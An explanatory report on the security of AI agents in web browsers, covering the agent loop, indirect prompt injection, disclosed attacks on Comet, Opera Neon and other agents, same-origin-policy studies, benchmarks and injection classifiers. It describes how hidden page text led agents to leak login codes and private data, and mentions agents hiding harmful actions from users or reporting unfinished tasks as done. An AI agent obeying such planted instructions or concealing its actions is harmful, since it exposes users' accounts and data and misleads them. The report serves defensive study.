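# Defence in depth for AI agents: what each layer of security must guarantee

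## What is an agentic browser, and what counts as a security guarantee?

An agentic browser is a web browser with a built-in or added AI agent that can read pages and act on them for the user. The agent is a language model running in a loop. It reads the situation, chooses an action, has software carry it out, and reads the result. For example, an agentic browser can book a flight by opening the airline's site, filling in the form and clicking the buttons, whereas an ordinary chatbot would only give advice.

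As of December 2026, several companies offer some form of agentic browsing. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* describes an experimental feature that shops, books travel and makes appointments, with access to every site where the user has already signed in. OpenAI has retired its separate browser, ChatGPT Atlas. Its *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* set 9 August 2026 as the browser's last day and pointed users to the ChatGPT desktop app and an extension for Chrome. According to Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages*, the extension's Work mode can fill in forms and send messages in open tabs, while its Chat mode only reads them. The privacy-focused browser Brave offers its agent for early testing to users who switch it on, and runs it in a separate profile without their usual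 logins.

### One request through the loop

Google's *The new era of browsing* advertises the company's Chrome assistant with the example of a user who asks for a flight to a conference. The assistant finds the old email with the event details, uses Google Flights to recommend a flight, and later drafts a message telling colleagues the arrival time.

The loop starts when the browser's software sends the model a request. In Google's documentation for Computer Use, which developers use to build such agents, the request contains the user's words, some settings and a screenshot of the current page. These enter the context window, which is the text and images available to the model when it chooses its next action. The model replies with a tool call. A tool is an operation the model can request from the software, such as opening a page, clicking or sending an email. In Google's flight example,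 the model requests a click at position 450, 120 and notes that the purpose is to select the search box and type the destination. The position is on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, so the software converts it to pixels. On a screen 1,440 pixels wide and 900 high, the click lands 648 pixels across and 108 down. The software then sends the model a new screenshot, the model requests the next operation, and the loop repeats until the task ends.

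The model never interacts directly with the airline's site. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, explains that the model emits a structured request, and other code runs the operation and returns the result. This is the most useful fact about the loop for security, because every action passes through ordinary software that can block it before it has any effect.

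The agent's memory and its use of the user's session also make the loop dangerous. In Anthropic's version, each new request includes the earlier messages and the latest result, so text from the first page is still in the context window when the agent reaches the payment page, unless the software removes it. When a user signs in to a site, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends with later requests to identify the user. If the agent works in the same browser, its requests include the same cookie. Google's auto browse aims to ask for confirmation before it sends a message, and may hand the final payment back to the user, but between those points it acts as the signed-in user.

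### Origins and injected instructions

Browsers already keep sites apart with the same-origin policy, which stops scripts from one origin reading the content of another. A page's origin is the scheme, host and port of its web address, and two pages share an origin only if all three match. The http and https versions of a single site therefore have different origins. An airline and a webmail service also have different origins, so a script on the airline's page cannot read the user's mail, even when the mailbox is open in the next tab.

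Unlike a script on a page, an agent reads the email and the airline's page into one context window and can type into one site what it read on the other. The traveller wants this, since the date in the email has to reach the airline's form. But it also lets the agent move data across a boundary that the browser otherwise enforces. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026), a paper on agents that grant access their users never asked for, cites several studies of released products in which agents moved data across this boundary.

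Indirect prompt injection exploits this position. An attacker places instructions in a page, email or file, and the agent reads them and follows them as if the user had given them. *SPIDES* (2026), a paper on controlling data flow in browser agents, credits the idea to Greshake and colleagues in 2023. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes how Brave's security team demonstrated it on Perplexity's Comet browser two years later. The attacker needs neither the user's password nor control of the site. Google's guidance for developers of browser agents (2026) warns that a trustworthy site can pass on malicious instructions in third-party content, such as user comments. In the traveller's case, a review of an airport hotel could carry the instructions. According to Google's help page for auto browse, an agent might, for example, copy private information out of a user's email and post it on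 a public website, or send the emails themselves to an outside service.

False information can do damage even if it contains no instructions. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, lists malicious data injection as a separate kind of attack, and one example is payment details supplied by an attacker. Even a perfect safeguard against injected instructions would not stop an agent from paying the wrong account because a web page gave the wrong number.

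### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

A language model receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the text of the web page as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words in numerical form), and computes its output from the whole sequence. According to Google's guidance, this is why models are open to indirect prompt injection, and nobody can guarantee safety inside the model itself. Giving the model screenshots does not avoid the problem. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) describes attacks that slightly change a page's appearance so that the image steers the agent towards the attacker's task.

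A programmer can send a database a command through one channel and a customer's name through another, and the database will not run the name as a command, whatever the name contains. A language model has no channel that guarantees text won't be treated as a command. Developers can label a page's text as a tool result, as Anthropic and Google do, although both companies' interfaces put that result in the same type of message as the user's own. Developers can also train the model to give such text less weight. But the model still has to interpret the label, and training only makes it tend to discount the text, so neither guarantees that the model won't follow instructions in it.

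Google's advice on "spotlighting", marking off untrusted content and telling the model to treat it as data, shows the limits of labelling. If a developer wraps the content in tags, an attacker may be able to forge the closing tag, so that the rest of the text seems to come from outside the tagged block. Encoding the content in Base64, which rewrites text in a fixed set of characters, prevents this forgery but makes the text about a third longer. The model still has to decode the content to use it, and then only its training and instructions keep it from following any commands the content contains.

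A developer also can't tell the agent to ignore every instruction on a page, because web pages are full of instructions the user wants it to follow, such as entering a date in a certain format or choosing a seat before paying. Kim and colleagues think the unclear boundary between these instructions and malicious ones causes more of the false alarms in filters for malicious input than any inaccuracy in the filters does.

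### Older ideas from computer security

Engineers had to contain programs they could not fully trust long before language models existed. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for shared computers, two of which recur throughout the work on agents. Least privilege means that every program and every user operates with the smallest set of privileges needed for the job. Saltzer and Schroeder saw its main purpose as limiting the damage from an accident or error. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. They were suspicious of designs that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. In the flight example, least privilege would give the agent access to only the airline's site and the one relevant email. Under complete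 mediation, the system would check each page load and click, including those that come after the user has approved a plan.

A system can check every access and still go wrong. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates this with a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the machine can run, let users name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics, so the engineers had given it permission to write files in its own directory, which also contained the company's billing records. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the records.

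Hardy traced the loss to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its own permission. The compiler had no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. He called such a program a confused deputy. His remedy was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use the object it names. With capabilities, the user would have had to supply a ticket for the output file, and had none for the billing records.

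An agentic browser is in much the same position as the compiler. It acts with the authority of the user's sessions, but a stranger's page can determine what it acts on. When the agent clicks, the bank's server receives a valid session and has no record of whether the user or the page prompted the click.

Defence in depth means using several safeguards, so that an attack that gets past one meets another. Kim and colleagues apply it to agents stage by stage, with filters on what the agent reads, controls on data while it works and checks on what it sends out. They caution that adding layers does not always improve safety, because one layer can weaken another. For example, a filter that cleans incoming text may delete the safety instructions that a later safeguard relies on.

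### What a guarantee is

A security guarantee is a statement of what cannot happen under specified assumptions. Saltzer and Schroeder explained that such statements are hard to support because security is a negative requirement. To prove that a system is secure, its designers must show that they have anticipated every possible threat, so a narrower claim is easier to defend.

In Google's auto browse, for example, Google Password Manager can sign the agent in to a site with the user's permission, and Google states that it does not share the password with the model. The model then cannot reveal that password, because the password never enters its context window. This guarantee assumes that the password manager works as Google describes and that the password does not reach the model another way, such as in an old email. It does not cover anything the agent does after signing in.

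To support a security guarantee, a safeguard must be deterministic, meaning that ordinary software enforces a rule with the same result every time, whatever the model outputs. A probabilistic safeguard relies on a model's judgement, so it sometimes fails. According to *SPIDES*, most defences now used against prompt injection are probabilistic.

Suppose an attacker injects text that instructs the flight agent to send the traveller's itinerary to an unknown server. "The model usually refuses" describes how the model behaved on the attacks that people tried, whereas "the software cannot send this request" is a claim about the program that sends the agent's requests. If that program contacts only the airline and the mail service, the itinerary won't reach the unknown server even if the model follows the injected instructions. This assumes that the list of allowed sites is right, that every request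 goes through the program and that the program has no exploitable flaw. Even then, the agent could email the itinerary to the wrong person, because the mail service is on the list.

*The Agent Clicks Approve* cites an experiment that separates what the model chooses from what the software allows. Researchers submitted the same model-issued action under broad credentials and again under credentials limited to the task. Since the action was the same both times, the scope of the credentials determined whether it went through.

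Failure rates that sound low can still be too high. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes a hundred has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. *Building Browser Agents* concludes that even minimal failure rates are unacceptable for agents with access to email, banking or company systems. Probabilistic safeguards are still useful, because many requirements cannot be written as rules; a list of permitted sites, for example, cannot establish whether the traveller wanted the morning flight.

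The label "deterministic" also needs some care, because Google's guidance applies it to both a request for the user's confirmation and a system instruction about untrusted content. Software can guarantee that the request appears on the screen, but not that the user reads it. The system instruction is probabilistic because it depends on the model's judgement.

### Two sources of harm, and the layers of a defence

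Brave wants to protect its users both from attackers who plant instructions on websites and from models that get confused and take harmful actions with no attacker involved. Google's help page also treats these risks separately. The mistakes it lists include clicking the wrong link, ordering the wrong quantity, buying something without permission and reporting a task as done when it is not. A filter for injected instructions does not stop an agent from mistakenly booking a flight in the wrong month. Least privilege helps with both risks because it limits what the agent can do, whatever the cause. Attackers can also exploit a model's mistakes. Kim and colleagues describe attackers who noticed that models often invent the same names for software packages and registered malicious packages under those names.

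A defence has several layers, starting with the model itself. Training and instructions make the model less likely to obey text written by a stranger, but don't rule it out. Tool restrictions limit which operations the model can request. Permissions determine whether the agent may use a tool at a given moment, based on the task, the data involved and what the agent has already read. Separation keeps the agent away from accounts and sites that the task doesn't need. Information-flow control labels data by who may influence it and who may read it, and blocks actions that would violate those labels. An action checker, a second model, compares a proposed action with the user's request before the software carries it out. The software around the model must enforce all of these rules and leave no way for an action to bypass them.

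## Which assumptions of web security fail when an agent does the browsing?

In August 2025, Brave published an attack on Comet, an agentic browser from the AI search company Perplexity. Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security* demonstrated it on a Reddit post with a comment that contained instructions hidden behind a spoiler tag. When the user clicked a button to summarise the post, Comet passed the page's text to its model without separating it from the user's request. The agent then read the user's email address on their Perplexity account page, found a one-time login code in their Gmail inbox, and posted both in a reply to the comment. The attacker could then take over the Perplexity account without the user doing anything after clicking the button.

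### Why the browser's protections did not apply

Reddit displayed a comment, and Perplexity and Gmail showed private pages to a browser that sent a valid cookie, so the attacker did not need to break into any of the three sites. The same-origin policy still applied to scripts, as did cross-origin resource sharing (CORS), which lets a site declare which other origins may read its responses. Chaikin and Sahib call both protections "effectively useless" against this attack.

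The same-origin policy depends on treating scripts and people differently. Browsers confine a script to its own origin because it acts automatically and may come from anyone. They let a person copy an account number from one tab to another because their designers assumed that the person meant to do it. An agent acts automatically, like a script, but can move between sites as freely as a person. Comet's agent opened Gmail as a separate page, so there was no cross-origin request to block. It carried the address and the code between sites in its context window, which neither the same-origin policy nor CORS covers.

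The emailed one-time login code failed because it relied on a different assumption, that only the account's owner can read the inbox. If an agent can read it too, whoever steers the agent can get the code.

Comet's agent also had far more access than its task needed. It had to read only one page to summarise a discussion, and Chaikin and Sahib question why a browser would need to open the user's email account, or read data from every logged-in site, to do that. Least privilege would have limited the damage even after the model had followed the instructions in the comment.

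### The fixes, and the new ways in

Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025. Perplexity released a first fix two days later, but Brave retested the next day and found the fix incomplete. By 13 August the flaw appeared to be gone, and Brave published its account a week later. Further tests after publication showed that Perplexity had still not fully stopped this kind of attack, so Brave reported it again. PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* quotes Perplexity's head of communications as saying that the company had fixed the flaw with Brave's help. Both accounts may be accurate, since a fix can block the attack that researchers demonstrated but not variations on it.

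In October, Brave published more ways to get instructions into an agent's context window. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, reported that Comet's model could read screenshot text too faint for a person to notice. Another agentic browser, Fellou, sent a page's content to its model as soon as the user asked to visit the page, even without a request for a summary. Later that month, Chaikin and Sahib, in *Prompt injection flaw in Opera Neon*, described invisible page elements that led Opera's agent to copy the user's email address from their Opera account page and send it to an outside server. Opera accidentally dismissed the report, then reopened it and deployed a fix that held when Brave retested it.

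The attacks used different routes but gave the attacker much the same access, through an agent that could act in the user's sessions. Fixing one route leaves that access open to an attacker who finds another. Chaikin and Sahib concluded from the Comet attack that agentic browsing needs new security and privacy architectures. Brave was building a competing agent at the time, which gave it a commercial reason to look for faults in Comet, but university researchers and a security company have since found similar weaknesses in other products.

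### Seven browsers and their access to other sites

Each of Brave's demonstrations covered one attack on one product. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) compared how seven browsers let their agents read and act across origins in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*. They ran the tests at the University of Washington in January and February 2026, and tested ChatGPT Atlas both with and without Agent Mode, the setting that let it act on pages.

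Many of the tests used iframes, which are pages displayed inside other pages. Websites use them for advertisements, maps and payment forms. The same-origin policy separates an iframe from the page around it if they have different origins. Roesner and Kohlbrenner built a page about an invented person, Alice, who likes cats. They placed an iframe from another domain inside it, with text saying that Alice also likes horses. They then asked each agent which animals Alice likes, according to the website. If the answer included horses, the agent had read the iframe.

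They recorded a "yes" if an agent did something at least once, and repeated a failed test at least three times in new chats before recording a "no". Other tests checked whether the agent would type into a page when the user asked, and whether it would follow instructions written on a page. The test for page instructions was deliberately crude, with the user asking the agent to take any actions the page specified.

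| Browser | Reads iframes from another origin | Types into a page for the user | Followed the page's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes, with auto browse | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, no Agent Mode | No | Only after switching to Agent Mode | Only after switching to Agent Mode |
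| Brave Leo | No | No | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out one full demonstration, against Atlas in Agent Mode. The agent copied text from an iframe on one test site into a form on another, and the form sent it to the attacker's server. The attack also worked in reverse, with the iframe taking content from the surrounding page. They used a simplified injection and only their own test pages. OpenAI declined their report because it lacked a full end-to-end prompt injection. OpenAI has since retired Atlas, and the results do not show how its Chrome extension behaves.

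### Preconditions are not a working attack

To steal data this way, an attacker needs an agent that reads content from another origin, has some way to send it out, and follows the attacker's instructions. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the first two conditions, because they could read that content and enter text into a page. But their models refused the crude injection, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner did not find one that worked on these browsers.

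The preconditions show that, in these three browsers, the main remaining obstacle to the theft is the model's refusal to follow the page's instructions. Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that the same-origin policy is then only as strong as the agent's defences against prompt injection. The browsers therefore rely on a probabilistic safeguard instead of a deterministic one. The refusals are weak evidence of safety, because the study did not try to develop sophisticated injections.

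Other defences would stop some versions of the attack. A bank can forbid other sites to display its pages in an iframe, and browsers often withhold cookies from iframes embedded in another site, so the iframe would not show the user's account. A malicious page that embeds a bank is therefore less of a threat on the modern web than a malicious advertisement embedded in a page with private content, where the user is already signed in.

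The settings also matter. The researchers set Claude for Chrome to act without asking for confirmation at each step. It could also run its own JavaScript inside a page, including in iframes from other origins, which none of the other agents did. Claude for Chrome and Atlas in Agent Mode could read a password that the page displayed only as dots.

### Why the more limited agents did better

When the user clicked a button for a summary, Firefox AI Mode wrote its model a prompt that contained the text of the outer page but left out any iframes. The user could read this prompt in the chat window. An injected instruction could still distort the summary, but it could not make the model reveal iframe content that Firefox had never sent, and the agent could not type into the page.

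This protection comes from the software's design, so it does not depend on the model's judgement. It also limits the tool. Firefox withheld even iframes from the same origin as the page, although the same-origin policy allows access to them. The user could use the tool for summaries and questions, but not to book a flight.

For closed products, the researchers could not always tell whether an agent lacked access or had access and didn't use it. Copilot's answers suggested that Edge sent it no information about iframes. Atlas without Agent Mode sometimes included iframe content in early trials but later stopped, which suggests that the model may still have had access without using it. A "no" in the table therefore does not always mean that the software prevents access.

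The limited agents were still incautious in some respects. Copilot was the only agent that read open tabs from different origins without asking the user for permission. Every agent in the study could also read pages as the signed-in user saw them.

In the paper, Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend that people avoid agentic browsers for now. On their website, last updated in April 2026, they advise caution and describe Brave, Edge and Firefox as having more limited features but stronger security. Gifts from Microsoft, which makes Edge, partly funded the work.

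### Memory that outlasts the page

The same-origin policy also relies on the browser tracking where data came from. The browser keeps a record of a page's origin for as long as the page is open, but an agent may store a sentence in its memory without recording the source.

Near the end of their experiments, Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked Comet about all the animals Alice likes, and it drew its answer from several of their test pages and earlier chats. Atlas and Chrome with Gemini also combined information from different sites through their chat history. A malicious page could exploit this without giving the agent any instructions. Suppose a user visits a fake bank site that shows a false phone number. The agent might recognise the site as fake, but if the number stays in its memory without a reliable record of its source, the agent may offer it weeks later when the user asks how to call the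 bank. The researchers proposed this attack and observed the mixing of sources it would require, but they did not carry it out.

### Four trust zones and four violations

The attacks so far have combined the same few movements of data in different ways. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, which the security company published in January 2026, gives each movement a name. It divides an agentic browser and its surroundings into four trust zones, meaning areas that should not exchange data without control:

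- The chat context is the conversation and the software that runs the agent's loop.
- Third-party servers are the computers outside the user's control that run the model.
- Browsing origins are the sites the user visits, each of which counts as a separate zone.
- The external network is the rest of the internet, including pages and files from attackers.

Each of the agent's tools moves data between these zones. Trail of Bits sorts violations into four classes by the direction the data moves. "Injection" brings untrusted content into the chat context. "Context in" brings private data from a site into the chat context. "Reverse context in" uses the chat context to change something on a site or in the browser, such as which account the user is signed in to. "Context out" sends data from the chat context to the outside.

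What an attacker can do depends on the combination:

| Violations | What they permit | What Trail of Bits demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | False information in the agent's answers | The agent claimed that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon |
| Injection and reverse context in | Changes to the user's accounts or browser | The agent silently signed the user in to the attacker's account |
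| Injection and context out | Theft of data from the current chat or page | The agent leaked contact names and parts of messages from an Instagram page it was summarising |
| Injection, context in and context out | Theft of data from other sites | The agent fetched a name from a site where the user was signed in, and sent it out |

Brave's attack on Comet belongs in the last row. The Reddit comment was the injection, the account page and inbox supplied the private data, and the public reply leaked it. In the silent sign-in, no private data has to leave the browser during the attack. The user is signed in to an account that the attacker controls and may later enter private information there.

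The scheme is useful for defence because blocking any one movement an attack needs stops the attack. An agent that cannot use the user's logins cannot fetch private data from their accounts, even if it follows an injected instruction. Stopping data from leaving is difficult. Trail of Bits treats every tool that can make a web request as a possible exit, because the request can carry information, and its researchers got data out of browsers that restricted which sites the agent could contact.

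The report shows that these combinations worked in some browsers, but it gives no success rates. It does not name the browsers, because the vendors declined to coordinate a disclosure.

### How far the comparison with older attacks holds

Trail of Bits compares its attacks to two long-standing problems in web security. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a site to treat text as code. For example, the attacker posts a comment that contains a script, the site fails to neutralise it, and the script runs in the browser of everyone who reads the comment. In cross-site request forgery, an attacker's page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site. The browser attaches the visitor's cookie, so the other site accepts the request as the visitor's own.

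The comparison with cross-site scripting is right about the cause, since in both cases a system treats someone else's text as instructions. The Instagram attack is especially close to stored cross-site scripting, in which the attacker leaves a message on a site and waits for the victim to open it.

An injected script, however, runs with the origin of the site that contains it, and the same-origin policy stops it from reading data from other sites. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* points out that an attacker who targets an agent can plant text on one site and have the agent bring data there from another. A site can also rewrite the special characters in a comment and be sure that the browser will display them as text, because HTML has a fixed grammar. Developers have no equivalent way to make sure that a language model treats a comment only as text to read and not as instructions.

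Request forgery is a good comparison for the misuse of authority because the browser, like Hardy's compiler, uses the user's credentials for a request that the user did not intend. The same-origin policy normally keeps the attacker's page from reading the reply to a forged request, but an agent reads the reply and can pass it on. Trail of Bits therefore understates the problem when it calls its theft of data from another site "functionally identical" to request forgery.

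A common defence against request forgery also fails when an agent does the browsing. Many sites put a secret value in their forms and reject any submission without it, because a page from another origin cannot read the value. But an agent that opens and submits the real form sends the correct value. The silent sign-in is closer to ordinary request forgery, because the attacker only needs the browser to make the request.

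The older attacks therefore show what goes wrong better than they show how to fix it. Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to agents, and Google already tries to limit which origins Chrome's agent can use.

### When an attacker takes over a page's process

Browsers also separate sites through site isolation, which runs pages from different sites in separate operating-system processes. An attacker who exploits a bug to take control of one page's process needs a second flaw to escape that process and reach the user's other sites.

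Lee, Keum and colleagues, in *Site Isolation is Dead* (2026), found that an agent can remove the need for the second flaw. They studied two open-source agentic browsers and seven extensions. In these products a separate, trusted process runs the agent, but it accepts messages from the processes that display web pages. In eight of the nine, an attacker who controlled a page's process could send the agent a request that its software treated as the user's own. The agent would then read or act on other sites for the attacker. The exception, WebPilot, only read and summarised pages, so an attacker had no risky actions to request. All nine exposed stored data, such as chat histories or access keys for a paid model.

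In this attack, the false request arrives through the user's channel, so even a model that ignored every instruction on every web page would carry it out. The attack requires a serious browser bug. Lee and colleagues used known bugs in an older version of Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is built. Such bugs are not rare. The researchers counted, on average, at least one Chrome flaw every two months that let an attacker run code in a page's process. Trail of Bits reports that many agentic browsers are weeks or months behind on Chromium's security updates.

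### How often agents move data between sites

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, from June 2026, measures how often an attack succeeds, which none of the studies above did. It uses a benchmark called SOPBench, which tests whether an agent copies private data from one page (the source) into a page with a different origin (the sink).

The benchmark makes 50 pairings from ten categories of source page, including banking, email, insurance and pharmacy accounts, and five categories of sink page, which imitate X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. In the attacker-induced tests, the user first asks the agent to do something with private data on the source page, then gives it a harmless task on the sink page, such as replying to a comment. The attacker has injected content into the sink page to make the agent write down the private data there. The researchers counted a violation only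 if the agent entered text that exactly matched the data the attacker wanted.

The researchers tested five agentic browsers with a total of six models, though not every model in every browser. In the three open-source browsers, VisualWebArena, SeeAct and BrowserOS, they ran each pairing 100 times with each of three models. They had to operate Comet and Atlas by hand, so they ran each pairing only three times in those browsers.

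Three runs are too few to compare one pairing with another, but across all 50 pairings the attack succeeded in 66 per cent of runs with Atlas and, depending on the model, 61 to 67 per cent of runs with Comet. Comet had refused the crude injection in the University of Washington study a few months earlier. The set-ups differ, since SOPBench's agents visited the two pages one after the other and did not read an iframe, but the contrast supports Roesner and Kohlbrenner's warning about relying on a refusal.

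With BrowserOS running GPT-5.4, the success rate depended heavily on the page and the attacker's effort. On the Reddit pages, handwritten injections succeeded in 3 to 42 per cent of runs, depending on the kind of private data, and averaged 20 per cent. When a second model repeatedly revised the injected text in response to earlier results, the average rose to just over half. On the Google Forms pages, even the handwritten injections succeeded every time for nine of the ten kinds of data. The attacker controls the whole form in this scenario, but can only add a post or comment on Reddit. A form that asks for personal details also looks normal, which may contribute to the higher rate.

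The surrounding software also made some difference. With the smaller model GPT-5.4-mini, SeeAct's violation rate exceeded 80 per cent in 32 of the 50 pairings. BrowserOS, whose standing instructions warn the model about prompt injection, exceeded that rate in 21.

These rates do not predict how often real users will lose data, because in every attacker-induced test the agent had just handled the private information that the injected content asked for. Someone who leaves a comment on a public page usually cannot know which account a visitor's agent has just opened. Most of the pages were also synthetic, though in a smaller test with saved copies of real pages, BrowserOS still had violation rates of 40 to 100 per cent.

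### Leaks without an attacker

SOPBench also includes passive violations, in which the agent moves private data to another origin although nobody has planted any instructions. It tests these only in BrowserOS, with three models and nine pairings of pages. The private page sits in an iframe inside the sink page, and the user asks the agent for something harmless, such as summarising the page and writing the summary into a text box on it. In every run, the agent included the private data from the iframe in what it wrote.

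The 100 per cent figure applies only to this arrangement. When the agent visited the two pages one after the other, with no injected content, the researchers saw no passive violations. Sites with private data can often stop other sites from displaying their pages in an iframe, a limitation that also applies to Roesner and Kohlbrenner's attack. A private page that contains another company's feedback box might be a more realistic case, but SOPBench did not test that.

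It is also debatable whether the user authorised the transfer. The same-origin policy allows people to copy data between sites themselves, and this user asked for a summary of the whole page. The researchers count the transfer as a violation because the user never asked the agent to send data to another origin. Someone looking at a page cannot easily tell which parts of it come from other origins, so a request to summarise "this page" is poor evidence of consent.

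Better defences against prompt injection would not stop the leaks in the passive cases. There are no malicious instructions for a filter to find, and a model that never follows instructions in third-party text would still write the summary its user requested. To prevent these leaks, the browser has to track where the data came from and check where it is going, which the researchers' safeguard, SOPGuard, attempts to do.

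## Why is one safeguard not enough?

Three safeguards in or near the model can stop an attack that depends on injected instructions. Developers can mark outside text as untrusted, train the model to prefer the user's instructions, and use a classifier (a model that sorts content into categories) to look for injections. Google uses all three in Chrome, according to *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025). All three are probabilistic, because they depend on how a model interprets text that an attacker may have written to mislead it.

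### Training the model to prefer the user's instructions

Developers can train a model on pages and emails that contain instructions conflicting with the user's request, and reward it for keeping to the request. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5 to ignore injections in web pages and tool results, and that Anthropic also trained its Claude models against injections. Google has added known attacks to Gemini's training. The aim is for the model to give the developer's standing instructions and the user's request priority over anything on a page.

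This training has made crude attacks much less effective. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says attackers could once edit a Wikipedia article to include direct instructions to AI agents, and models with no training against such attacks often followed them. Most of the attacks OpenAI now sees against ChatGPT try to make it send private information from a conversation to a third party. In most of the cases OpenAI knows of, these attacks fail because the model's safety training leads it to refuse, but those cases exclude any successful attack that nobody noticed.

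Attackers can make a successful attack hard to notice. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran a public competition in which an attack counted only if the agent carried out a harmful action and hid it from the user. Over three weeks, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (about 3 per cent) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both companies have since released newer models.

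An agent still has to follow some outside instructions, such as those in a tool's documentation, as *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out. Training examples cannot include every way an attacker might disguise a harmful instruction as a useful one.

### Marking untrusted text

A model can apply an order of priority only if it can identify where each piece of text came from. Spotlighting marks text to show its source, and Google considers tags suitable for low-risk uses and Base64 encoding for high-risk ones. Google's sample instruction tells the model to decode the content only to evaluate it, never to carry out commands in it, and to give the user's request precedence. Software can guarantee that every tool result is marked, but not that the model will follow this instruction.

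Marking also fails if the software marks the wrong text. Google's guidance covers WebMCP, an interface through which websites offer tools to agents. A site can add a hint to a tool that its output is untrusted, but a malicious site has no reason to do so. A developer who marks only output with the hint would therefore miss the most dangerous text. Google's sample instruction avoids this by treating all WebMCP output as untrusted. But a site can also hide instructions in a tool's name or description, which the agent has to read before it can use the tool.

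### Classifiers that look for injections

A classifier can stop an injection even if the agent's own model would have followed it. Chrome's classifier checks every page the agent sees while the main model plans its next action. If the classifier judges that a page was deliberately written to turn the model against the user's goal, Chrome blocks actions based on that content. Google advises other developers to scan pages and tool descriptions before any tool runs, then scan each tool's output and replace it with an error message if the classifier finds an injection.

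Parker acknowledges that Chrome's classifier cannot flag everything. *BrowseSafe*, by Zhang and colleagues at Purdue University and Perplexity, gives an idea of how much such classifiers miss. They built a benchmark because earlier ones consisted mostly of single-line injections in simple text, which are easier to find than an instruction buried in a real web page.

The dataset contains 14,719 samples, with 3,680 set aside for testing. Each sample uses text from real websites, with personal information removed, wrapped in realistic HTML. The dataset also includes harmless elements that resemble attacks, so that a classifier cannot succeed just by looking for suspicious features. In the malicious samples, the injection is either hidden in a part of the page that users do not see or placed in visible text that a language model rewrote to make the injection match the page's subject.

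The researchers scored each classifier by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged pages that contain an injection, and recall is the share of injections that the classifier flags. F1 equals 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high.

| Classifier | F1 score |
|---|---|
| PromptGuard-2, two small models built to detect attacks | 35.0% and 36.0% |
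| gpt-oss-safeguard, two open models in two settings each | 73.0% to 79.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.0% |
| GPT-5, best setting | 85.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, best setting | 86.3% |
| BrowseSafe, fine-tuned by the researchers | 90.4% |

Even the best F1 score is compatible with many missed injections. If BrowseSafe's precision and recall were equal, it would miss nearly one injection in ten. A classifier that never raised a false alarm but missed 17.5 per cent of injections would have the same F1 score. The comparison also favours BrowseSafe over general-purpose models, because it was fine-tuned on samples produced by the same process as the test samples. The test samples were also fixed, so no attacker could revise an injection after BrowseSafe caught it.

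Developers can make a classifier more sensitive, but it will then raise more false alarms. If one page in 10,000 contains an injection and a classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless pages, it would wrongly interrupt the agent about 100 times for every real attack. The classifier also has to be fast, because a browser has to check every page. Letting Sonnet 4.5 reason before it answered raised its score from 80.7 to 86.3 per cent, but reasoning takes time.

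### Attack success rates in the laboratories' own tests

AI companies publish system cards, which report the tests they ran on a model before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, gives separate attack success rates for different settings. Each table cell shows the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of test scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

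| Setting for Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Without injection safeguards | With injection safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 10 | 2.64%; 10 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.26%; 31 of 40 | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87%; 38 of 40 | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |

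The coding and computer tests used probes as safeguards. Probes are Anthropic's name for classifiers that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. The browser test used auto mode, which combines the probes with a second classifier that can block the agent's actions.

The attacker in the coding tests was Shade, an automated tool that Gray Swan trained on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran unchanged against Fable 5.1. Gray Swan trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. With the same model and the same 40 scenarios, the attack success rate without probes rose from about 9 to 57 per cent. The rate therefore depends on the attacker as well as the defence.

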